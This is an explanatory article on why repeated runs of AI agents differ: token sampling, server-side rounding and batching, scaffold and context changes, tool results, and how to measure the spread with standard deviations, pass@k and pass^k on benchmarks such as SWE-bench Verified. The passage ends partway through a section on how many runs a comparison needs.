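# Telling signal from noise when AI agents give different results on repeated runs

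## How two runs of the same agent can differ

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and acting again. The tools may be a web search, a customer database or a command line. People use agents to write software, look things up, analyse data and deal with customers. An agent given the same input twice may take different actions or reach a different answer, even when nobody has changed anything on purpose. Only some of these differences matter, and from outside they look much like the ones that don't.

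A shop's agent might receive a message from a customer disputing a refund on order A173. In one run (a complete attempt at the task, started afresh), the agent looks up the order, finds that the shop owes the money and pays it. In another run on the same message, the agent hands the case to a human with the note "refund dispute", and the customer waits until Monday. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a similar dispute to trace how agents come to vary. In the paper's version, the two runs diverge where a few words of generated text name one tool instead of another.

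### From one token to a different action

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before each token the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, and T is a setting that goes by the name of temperature, the probability of token i is

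p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for something the refund agent could do next, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate to a human | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
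| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then has to pick one token. If it samples, it draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and checks whose stretch of the line the number falls in. At temperature 1 the order lookup occupies the line from 0 to 0.637, and escalation the next stretch, up to 0.839. A draw of 0.50 therefore produces the run in which the agent looks up the order, and a draw of 0.70 produces the run in which it escalates. Nothing else has to differ. (Real tool names usually take several tokens, and the runs part at the first token that is not the same.)

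Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most probable token, so escalation falls from about one run in five at temperature 1 to about one in eleven at 0.5. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software normally skips the random draw and takes the most probable token. Developers cannot always change this setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature it receives. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

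This token loop runs inside a larger loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the scaffold, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

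An agent's model computes each token from the text before it, including its own earlier output and the results of tool calls, so an early difference between runs can grow at any later step. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that queries a database for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. This small change to the query may change every figure the agent then calculates. But a difference can also die out. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) cites two studies of repeated agent runs whose trajectories (the full records of what the agents wrote, called and got back) diverged early but did not necessarily end in different results.

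### Where the difference gets in

Hydari and Iqbal locate the sources of variation in five layers: token sampling, model serving, context construction, parsing and orchestration, and tool responses.

Sampling is the easiest source of variation to repeat exactly, because a pseudo-random number generator that starts from the same number, its seed, produces the same sequence of draws. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an ordinary processor. Given the same prompt and seed, the two copies should pick the same 40 tokens, even though both are sampling. At each step, the same text gives the same probabilities, and the same probabilities and draw give the same token. Adding that token to both texts keeps them identical, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. It fails as soon as the same text gives different probabilities.

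On a commercial provider's servers, identical requests can produce different results even with the same seed. A server processes many customers' requests together, and which requests it groups can change the rounding in its arithmetic. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the resulting shifts in probability are largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, a range that includes three of the refund agent's four options at temperature 1. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent a model the same request, byte for byte, 50 times, so any seed it included was also the same. The request asked for a program that reproduces the rules of a small test environment. The first three replies were three different programs, and 18 of the 50 were exactly right. These counts don't show how much of the variation came from sampling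 and how much from the servers.

Bugs in the serving system can also make runs differ. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so one user could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. A separate compiler bug could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next.

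Two runs with the same user message can still give the model different input, because that message is only part of what the model receives. According to Bolin, Codex puts other text before it, including a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions, the current working directory, the user's command shell and a list of the available tools. An early version had a bug that listed some tools in an inconsistent order, so identical requests could reach the model as different strings of tokens. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model continues from that.

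Changes to this layer can be hard to spot. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes around the model:

- Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons.
- A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour.
- A new instruction told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Together with other prompt changes it hurt coding quality, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

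This did not affect developers who called the models directly, without the coding agent. But a Claude Code user who entered the same prompt in February and in April was not repeating the same experiment.

Parsing and orchestration cover how the scaffold turns the model's text into an action, checks it, retries after a failure and gives up after a time limit. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the infotainment screens of cars and reports five runs of each of six test scenarios. Two of the scenarios came out right in four runs and ended in an error in the other, in both cases because a translation step had reached its retry limit. The model's verdict on the car had not changed. A retry can also change which model responds. A developer can have requests that Claude Opus 5.5 declines sent to another model. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, most other models cannot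 read the reasoning Opus 5.5 has already produced, in which case the system drops it. Two runs of the same agent may therefore use different models working from different context.

The last layer is outside the agent. The agent can make the same lookup in two runs and get different results because an employee updated the order in between. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the random number generator. To repeat such a run, someone has to freeze the database or record the lookup's result and feed it back to the agent, which is called a replay.

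*ContractBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect time limits and similar constraints, removes many outside sources of variation by using a simulated clock, seeded randomness, fixed model versions and temperature zero. Over three runs per task, 25 of its 33 tasks came out essentially the same every time. The researchers attribute the variation in the other eight to the agent's strategy under tight deadlines or rate limits, with all else held fixed. This is slightly overstated, because their controls don't cover the model providers' servers. The strategy did vary, but a rounding difference on those servers may have caused the change.

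Hydari and Iqbal insist on separating a source of variation from its manifestation (a different tool call, say) and from its consequence for the business. The customer's wait until Monday could have any of five causes, each needing a different repair: the draw came out at 0.70, a busy server shifted the probabilities, the scaffold left the refund policy out of the prompt, the lookup timed out and a fallback rule escalated the case, or the database showed that a colleague had already paid.

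### Three everyday explanations

When two runs differ, people tend to suspect that the tools returned different results, that the agent interpreted the request differently, or that it reasoned differently from the same material.

Different tool results point to the tool layer, or to orchestration if a timeout left the agent with no result. If the agent interprets the request differently in each run, the cause may be the context, such as different instructions or a shortened history. It may also be sampling, if the request is ambiguous. For example, "refund my last order" could mean the last one placed or the last one delivered, and a single random draw can determine which meaning the agent uses. If the prompt and tool results match up to the point where the runs diverge, the agent reasoned differently from the same material, and the source is sampling or serving.

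The causes of a difference become harder to separate as a run goes on. An agent that words its search differently gets different results back, and someone who compares only the results will blame the search engine. It is safer to find the first point at which the two trajectories differ. If the agent made the same call and got a different answer, the tool changed. If the calls already differed, the cause lies earlier. This comparison requires a log of the prompt as the scaffold built it and of each call, result and retry, as well as the final answers.

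### Measuring the spread

The usual measures of spread for scores are the variance and the standard deviation. *MemCode* (2026) repeatedly tested a memory system for agents on 1,540 questions about long conversations, at temperature zero. In five of the runs, the system answered 1,200, 1,199, 1,210, 1,207 and 1,212 questions correctly. The mean is 1,205.6, and the runs differ from it by −5.6, −6.6, +4.4, +1.4 and +6.4. The squares of these differences add up to 137.2, and dividing by four gives a variance of 34.3. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the mean is calculated from the same five scores and so is a little too close to them. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of one run from the mean, is the square root of the variance, here about 5.9 questions, or 0.4 percentage points. A sixth run scored 1,203, which is 2.6 below the mean and so within one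 standard deviation.

Two runs of the same agent can solve a similar number of tasks without solving the same ones. In *ReFold* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's working context, one configuration solved 37 of 50 tasks in its first run and 39 in its second. The second run failed three tasks that the first had solved and solved five that the first had failed, so eight outcomes changed although the total rose by only two.

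When a language model acts as the judge, the grading also varies between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, repeating the whole test three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points for two models. Grading the same fixed trajectories three times gave 0.95 and 0.79. These are rough estimates because each comes from only three repeats, but much of the variation that seems to come from the agent may come from the judge.

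### Signal or noise depends on the question

You can't tell from a standard deviation whether the variation matters. Suppose a refund agent escalates one in five disputes, and nothing in the disputes explains which ones it escalates.

That variation is noise to someone comparing this agent with a rival. Over 50 disputes, the number of escalations will typically land about three away from the expected ten by luck alone, so a gap of two or three between the agents is no evidence that one is better. *ReFold* used repeated runs to set a similar threshold. It ran seven configurations twice, found that six of the pairs differed by one to three tasks out of 50, and treated gaps of up to four tasks as run-to-run noise. The seventh pair, from the configuration that worked closest to its context limit, differed by eight tasks, which is the interesting result for anyone asking where the agent becomes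 fragile.

For someone checking a single case, the same one-in-five rate means that this customer's dispute could easily have gone the other way, so another run or a human review may be worthwhile. A manager about to deploy the agent can use the rate to decide how many support staff to hire. If a thousand disputes come in each week, roughly two hundred will go to the support staff.

Mandl and colleagues define this formally. Let π(y) be the properties of a result y that the next step in a process uses. Two results y and y′ are equivalent for that process if π(y) = π(y′), however much they differ otherwise. For a coding agent, π might cover tested behaviour, new dependencies and security findings, but not code layout. For the refund agent's accounts department, π covers the amount and the account it goes to, and the wording of the apology is noise. An editor responsible for the shop's tone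 would choose a different π, which might cover little except the apology.

Evaluators have to choose their question, and have some idea of how much results ordinarily vary, before they measure. When Anthropic had bugs in 2025 and again in 2026, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The engineers wanted to know whether something had changed since the previous week, and for that question the usual mix of good and bad sessions was enough noise to hide real bugs for weeks.

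## The same prompt sent a thousand times at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of this. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

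All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace came next, written as "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in the other eight. Those eight make up at most eight of the 80 versions, so the 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later in the text.

Queens is part of New York City, so the difference is noise to a reader who wants to know where Feynman was born. But the lab was testing whether the software that runs the model returns the same output for the same input, so even a single differing character is a signal.

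### How a stranger's request changes a word

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, so the rounding affects later digits, but the order can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

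To compute a token's score, a graphics processor (GPU) spreads an enormous number of such additions over many cores. The random order in which the cores finish typically doesn't affect the score, though people often blame it for the variation. It can change a total when the GPU uses an operation called an atomic add, where each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it is ready, but the calculation that turns a prompt into token scores typically contains no atomic adds. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU and repeated the calculation 1,000 times, every repeat matched the first result exactly.

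The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. When a kernel, the program that does the arithmetic on a GPU, has plenty of requests to work on, it can give each request's sum to a single core, which adds the numbers from start to finish. When there are only a few requests, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel may split a sum of 100 numbers into five groups of 20, add up the groups in parallel and combine the five subtotals. This is faster, but the rounding comes out differently.

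The lab showed the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the result, yet the two results differed by as much as 1,669. The test used products of up to a million, which makes the rounding errors look large. Each version of the calculation gives the same result every time, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same outputs. A customer can't arrange this, because the set includes other customers' requests.

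Usually none of this affects the text, because one token scores far higher than the others. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose that after "1918, in" the token that starts "Queens" scores 20.13 and the one that starts "New York City" scores 20.11. If rounding can move either score by 0.02, a change in the server's load can reverse their order, and the texts diverge at that token.

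At temperature zero, the split of 992 to eight therefore only reflects how often the rounding left "Queens" with the higher probability. It doesn't mean that the model gave "Queens" a probability of 99.2%. The two probabilities may have been almost equal.

Caching can also change the output. A server often stores its intermediate results for text it has processed and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that processes text in blocks of 32 tokens. With nothing cached, 128 tokens make four blocks. If 80 are cached, a kernel that handles cached and new tokens separately makes three blocks from the 80 and two from the remaining 48, so it groups the additions differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, and the cached and uncached outputs can still differ. Agents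 are especially likely to be affected because each step reuses most of the previous prompt.

Providers can also replace the model or the kernels without notice, so *Belief-State Engine* (2026) runs any two methods it compares on the same day.

### Fixing the order of addition

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever other requests the server processes with it. To achieve this, the lab rewrote the three kinds of operation in which the order of addition matters: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones). For attention, the usual method divides the text into as many equal pieces as it takes to keep the cores busy, say four pieces of 250 tokens for a text of 1,000. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so the same text always becomes three pieces of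 256 tokens and one of 232, however busy the server is. With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

Deterministic software makes the server slower. In the lab's speed test, a smaller model on one GPU answered 1,000 short requests in 26 seconds with the ordinary software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34% after SGLang's developers built the kernels into their program for running models on servers.

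Later measurements vary widely. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM on two larger models and found that they took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. The highest ratios come from overloaded servers. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance which one the server will use, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. These are the developers' own figures, and Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic.

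There are other ways to make outputs repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding each batch to a standard shape, so that the kernels always see the same arrangement. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens at full speed, checking them with a fixed order of addition, and going back wherever the results differ. It argues against batch-invariant kernels because they also slow down requests that don't need determinism. In one test, a single request that needed it forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

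In 2026 the two main open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both support batch invariance, but neither turns it on by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta. It works on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, whereas earlier vLLM documentation covered only NVIDIA's H and B series. The developers have tested it on many open models, including several from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. With SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, users can also get repeatable text above temperature zero by fixing the seed, and different seeds still give different texts.

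All of this helps people who run their own servers, but users of a hosted model can't switch the feature on. Even two deterministic servers may give different outputs for the same prompt. Xin and colleagues promise identical output only within one deployment, with the same model, hardware and settings.

### From different words to different answers

The Feynman test used one prompt and didn't grade the answers. A year earlier, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) had measured how much this kind of variation affects benchmark scores. It ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs.

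The table shows some of their results for prompts that included a few worked examples. "Right every time" counts the questions a model answered correctly in all ten runs, and "right at least once" counts those it answered correctly in at least one.

| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right every time | Median run | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
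| GPT-4o, following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, joke versions of names | 0% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, college mathematics | 0% | 25.0% | 22.0% | 54.5% | 85.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 31.5% | 75.0% |

On the easy task, mostly the wording varied. In college mathematics, the answers varied too. On 72 of the 100 questions, Mixtral was right in some runs and wrong in others. Its total score varied much less, because gains on some questions partly cancelled out losses on others.

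Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because other companies were running the models. They suspected the shortcuts that servers use to handle many requests. One good piece of evidence was that the smallest Llama model gave identical results on their own GPUs without those shortcuts. They also found that longer outputs were less stable, which fits this explanation because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Coding agents write far more than a multiple-choice answer, so their output should be even less stable at temperature zero. Some of the disagreement may have come from the program that extracted the answers, which the researchers admit relied on many hard-coded rules.

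These models are old now. Xin and colleagues ran a newer and better controlled test on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B. They gave both models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero and changed only the load on the server, sending eight problems at a time, then 64, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen and 484 for Llama, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.71% and 94.01%, a range of four problems. Someone comparing these models by their scores could therefore ignore the load, but any single answer had up to a 2.5% chance of being one that changed with it.

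Hosted models are harder to test, partly because many no longer accept a temperature setting. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 series does not let users set one. DeepSeek's R1 accepts the setting but ignores it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on an economics exam, the researcher sent R1 the same question twice at temperature zero and got the same correct answer by two different derivations.

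*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counts the different sequences of actions an agent takes in five runs on the same question. At a nominal temperature of zero, the average was 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.4 for GPT-5, and 1.0 (no variation) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5's average rose only to 1.5 and 1.6 at higher temperatures. If the setting had no effect on GPT-5, its three averages measure the same thing. The averages of 1.0 are encouraging, but they come from 20 questions and count only actions, so the wording may still have varied.

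### Thirty runs of each way of reasoning

So far the model has answered in one go, but developers often put a procedure around it, such as asking it to write out its steps, taking a vote among several attempts or searching through partial solutions. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether benchmark rankings of such systems would survive a second run. It compared ten procedures on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and also compared twelve models with the same plain prompt. The six tasks included number puzzles, programming, science problems and sonnets. The study repeated each combination 30 times, mostly at temperature 0.7, so the results include the effects of both ordinary sampling and the servers.

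On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best procedure beat its nearest rival in 77% of the paired runs, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%. A researcher who ran each system once would therefore have had roughly a one-in-four chance of not seeing the best procedure come out ahead, and a one-in-eight chance of not seeing the best model do so. The procedures could look up documents on this task, so their results didn't depend on reasoning alone. The models had only the prompt, so 88% is the better guide to how much reasoning alone can vary.

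More runs make an average score more precise, though with diminishing returns. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average was typically about five percentage points wide. With ten runs, it narrowed to 2.3 points for the procedures and 3.2 for the models, and with 30 runs, to a little under two for both.

Potatmitis and colleagues also estimated where the variation in the scores came from. About three quarters came from the tasks, the systems, the difficulty of the questions and similar factors. Around 1% came from whole runs that went better or worse than usual. That 1% probably understates how much results vary between runs, because about a quarter of the variation was left over. The analysis had already allowed for which system was answering which question, so most of this remainder should come from the same system getting the same question right in one run and wrong in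 another.

The researchers then tried to reduce the spread by lowering the temperature to zero. This did not narrow it, and in several cases the middle half of the scores covered a wider range at zero than at 0.7. They conclude that token sampling isn't the main cause. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the three procedures they tested, Fleet of Agents, also chooses at random which partial solutions to pursue, and the temperature doesn't control those choices. The result does show that users of these procedures can't expect temperature zero to make the scores stable.

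Clearer prompts and better extraction of answers raised the average scores but left the spread unchanged. More reasoning effort cost more and had no reliable effect on the average or the spread. In a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, replacing the model's judgements of its partial solutions with a checker that was always right raised scores and narrowed the spread. Some of the variation had therefore come from the model misjudging its progress. Larger models' scores also varied less than those of smaller models from the same family.

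### Uses and limits of exact repetition

Bitwise determinism, where every bit of the output is the same each time, is most useful for debugging. If a developer changes one line of a scaffold and the output changes on a deterministic server, the new line caused it, whereas on an ordinary server the cause might have been the server's load. Determinism also makes replays exact, so someone can stop the replay of an agent's run just before a mistake and see the model's input at that point. Xin and colleagues point out that an outsider with the same set-up could check a claimed output by generating it again.

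Developers also want determinism for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The software for generating outputs and the software for training may round differently, so the model in effect learns from the outputs of a slightly different model. In one training run by Xin and colleagues, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with the ordinary software. When they made the generation and training software match exactly, the reward reached 0.843.

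Many applications don't need every model call to be deterministic. Mandl and colleagues argue that a business process can behave predictably without this, although some kinds of financial work may require it.

A deterministic model can still be wrong. SGLang's deterministic mode gave exactly the same text for the mathematics problems at every load where Xin and colleagues compared it, and Qwen scored 93.63%. It got 84 problems wrong and would miss the same ones if run again. There is also no single correct order of addition for a server to use. Two different settings of Detent, each repeatable, scored 93.48% and 94.16% on the same problems.

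Identical outputs can also hide how close the model was to giving a different answer. On a batch-invariant server, 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt have a standard deviation of zero because the server computes each run the same way, even though the model may still assign nearly equal probabilities to the two birthplaces.

And it holds only for exactly the same prompt. Changing "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to "Who was Richard Feynman?" gives the model different numbers to add from the start, so it can choose a different word wherever two were nearly tied. As Potatmitis and colleagues note, a system can handle rewording well and still be inconsistent when it gets the same prompt twice, or the reverse. A shop that wants to know whether its agent treats customers alike has to test it with the different ways customers ask for a refund.

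## Ten runs of coding agents on 500 software tasks

Developers of coding agents often announce benchmark gains of two or three percentage points after running the agent once on each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines whether luck alone could produce gains of that size. Here, noise means any difference between runs of an unchanged agent.

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. Tests that the agent can't see then check the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the rest check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. The usual score is pass@1, the probability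 that a single run solves a task, averaged over all the tasks. With one run per task, the estimate of pass@1 is the share of tasks the agent solved.

The study covered three open models. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which has more features and which DeepSWE's developers used in training. The researchers ran each model in each scaffold at the temperature the model's developers suggest and again at zero. Ten runs of each of these 12 configurations on the 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

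### How far the scores moved

The table gives the mean score over ten runs and, after the ± sign, the run-to-run standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
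| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 points in the steadiest configuration and 6.0 in the least steady. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% at its suggested temperature. More runs of the same agents would have produced wider gaps, because ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations and twenty draws nearly four. The standard deviation doesn't grow with the number of runs, so it is the better figure to use in other comparisons.

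The median standard deviation across the 12 configurations was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent will differ by two points or more about a third of the time, and by three or more about one time in six. If a developer changes nothing, reruns the benchmark and sees a rise from 31% to 33%, that is therefore ordinary chance variation.

Chance can explain a spread of this size. If the agent solves task i with probability p(i), and the tasks' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score on 500 tasks is √(Σ p(i)(1 − p(i))) / 500. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, this would be 2.1 points if every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved. The measured figure is lower, at 1.5 points, as expected if the agent solves some tasks almost always and others almost never, since those tasks add little to the sum.

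Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread for any of the six combinations. In four of them, the standard deviation was higher at zero. These increases may be chance, since a standard deviation from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter. Potamitis and colleagues found much the same with the reasoning procedures in *ReasonBENCH*. Rounding on the servers still varies at temperature zero.

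Temperature zero cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. Both drops are many times larger than the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems, but they did not test other explanations, such as the model getting stuck in repetitive text at temperature zero. Qwen3-32B, the model DeepSWE-preview was trained from, lost nothing in nano-agent and 1.6 points in R2E-Gym, so the sensitivity seems to have come with the extra training. A developer who set DeepSWE-preview's temperature to zero to make its results repeatable would have lost at least a third of its score, and the results would still have varied between runs.

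### Solved once, solved every time

An average score doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves the same third of the tasks from one with a one-in-three chance of solving each. Two other measures do: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs solves a task, and pass^k, the probability that all k do, both averaged over tasks.

Suppose an agent has made m runs on each of N tasks and solved task i in c(i) of them. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimators are

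pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − c(i), k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ C(c(i), k) / C(m, k)

If the agent solved a task in four of ten runs, then of the 45 possible pairs of runs, six contain two successes and 15 contain two failures. The task therefore contributes 6/45, or 13%, to pass^2 and 1 − 15/45, or 67%, to pass@2. Squaring the 40% success rate would give 16% for pass^2, which is too high because it allows the same successful run to be counted twice in a pair. For k = 1, both formulas give the ordinary pass@1.

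DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4% at its suggested temperature. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks it would solve in some attempts but not others.

If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each run, pass@5 would be 87.9% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If the agent solved the same 34.4% of tasks on every run and no others, both would be 34.4%. The real agent is between these extremes, and its pass@1 doesn't show where. Three imaginary agents with the same pass@1 illustrate this.

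| Chance of solving each task | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every task | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on half the tasks, 0.5 on the other half | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 1 on 70% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the easy tasks contribute 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and the hard ones 0.5⁴ = 0.063, which average 0.36. Raising the average success rate to the fourth power gives 0.24, which is a third too low. For the same average success rate, an agent whose success varies more between tasks has a higher pass^k and a lower pass@k, so anyone who needs pass^k has to measure it task by task.

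A programmer who can recognise a correct patch may benefit from five attempts, and pass@5 is the most those attempts can achieve. If nobody will check the patches, pass^5 is closer to what the user needs to know.

Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a narrower gap, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more consistent. But the same model in R2E-Gym gained more from retries than any other configuration, rising 24.9 points from pass@1 to pass@5 at temperature zero. Consistency seems to belong to the model and scaffold together. (Their introduction gives 24.9 points as the widest gap between the best and worst cases. That can't be right, because DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 are already 37.4 points apart.)

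Newer agents show similar gaps. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work other than fixing issues, ran each configuration three times. For many models, pass^3 was a third to a half of pass@3.

### From one token to a failed patch

To find when runs diverge, the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same task and recorded the first position at which the tokens differed. If t(k, i) is the k-th token of run i, the point of first divergence between runs i and j is the smallest k for which t(k, i) ≠ t(k, j).

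Runs typically diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median point of divergence was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. For all three models in nano-agent, the runs had typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the task is to add a method that lets a program loop over the pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, both at temperature zero, began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94 the first run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code".

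The agent's first tool call in each run was a text search. In the first run, it guessed which file it needed and searched only there, while in the second it searched the whole directory. The guess was correct, but the agent then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and the tests failed. In the second run, the agent read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the task.

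Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference in wording that grew into opposite outcomes. The sequence of events is clear, but one pair of runs can't show that the wording decided the result. The two runs continued from different text after token 94, but each later step could also have changed the outcome. The first run, for example, could still have put the method in the right place. Restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates would test the claim.

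Runs also diverge early far more often than they end in different results. Five runs of Devstral-2 in nano-agent separate almost at once, but they would all succeed on 49.1% of the tasks and all fail on 23.8%, agreeing on nearly three quarters. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence but did not narrow the spread of scores, which suggests that when runs diverge has little to do with how much their scores vary. The researchers expect more variation on longer tasks but did not measure it. They also did not test scaffolds that shorten the conversation during a run, as Codex does.

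### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents have true scores that differ by δ points, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ across runs. The average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

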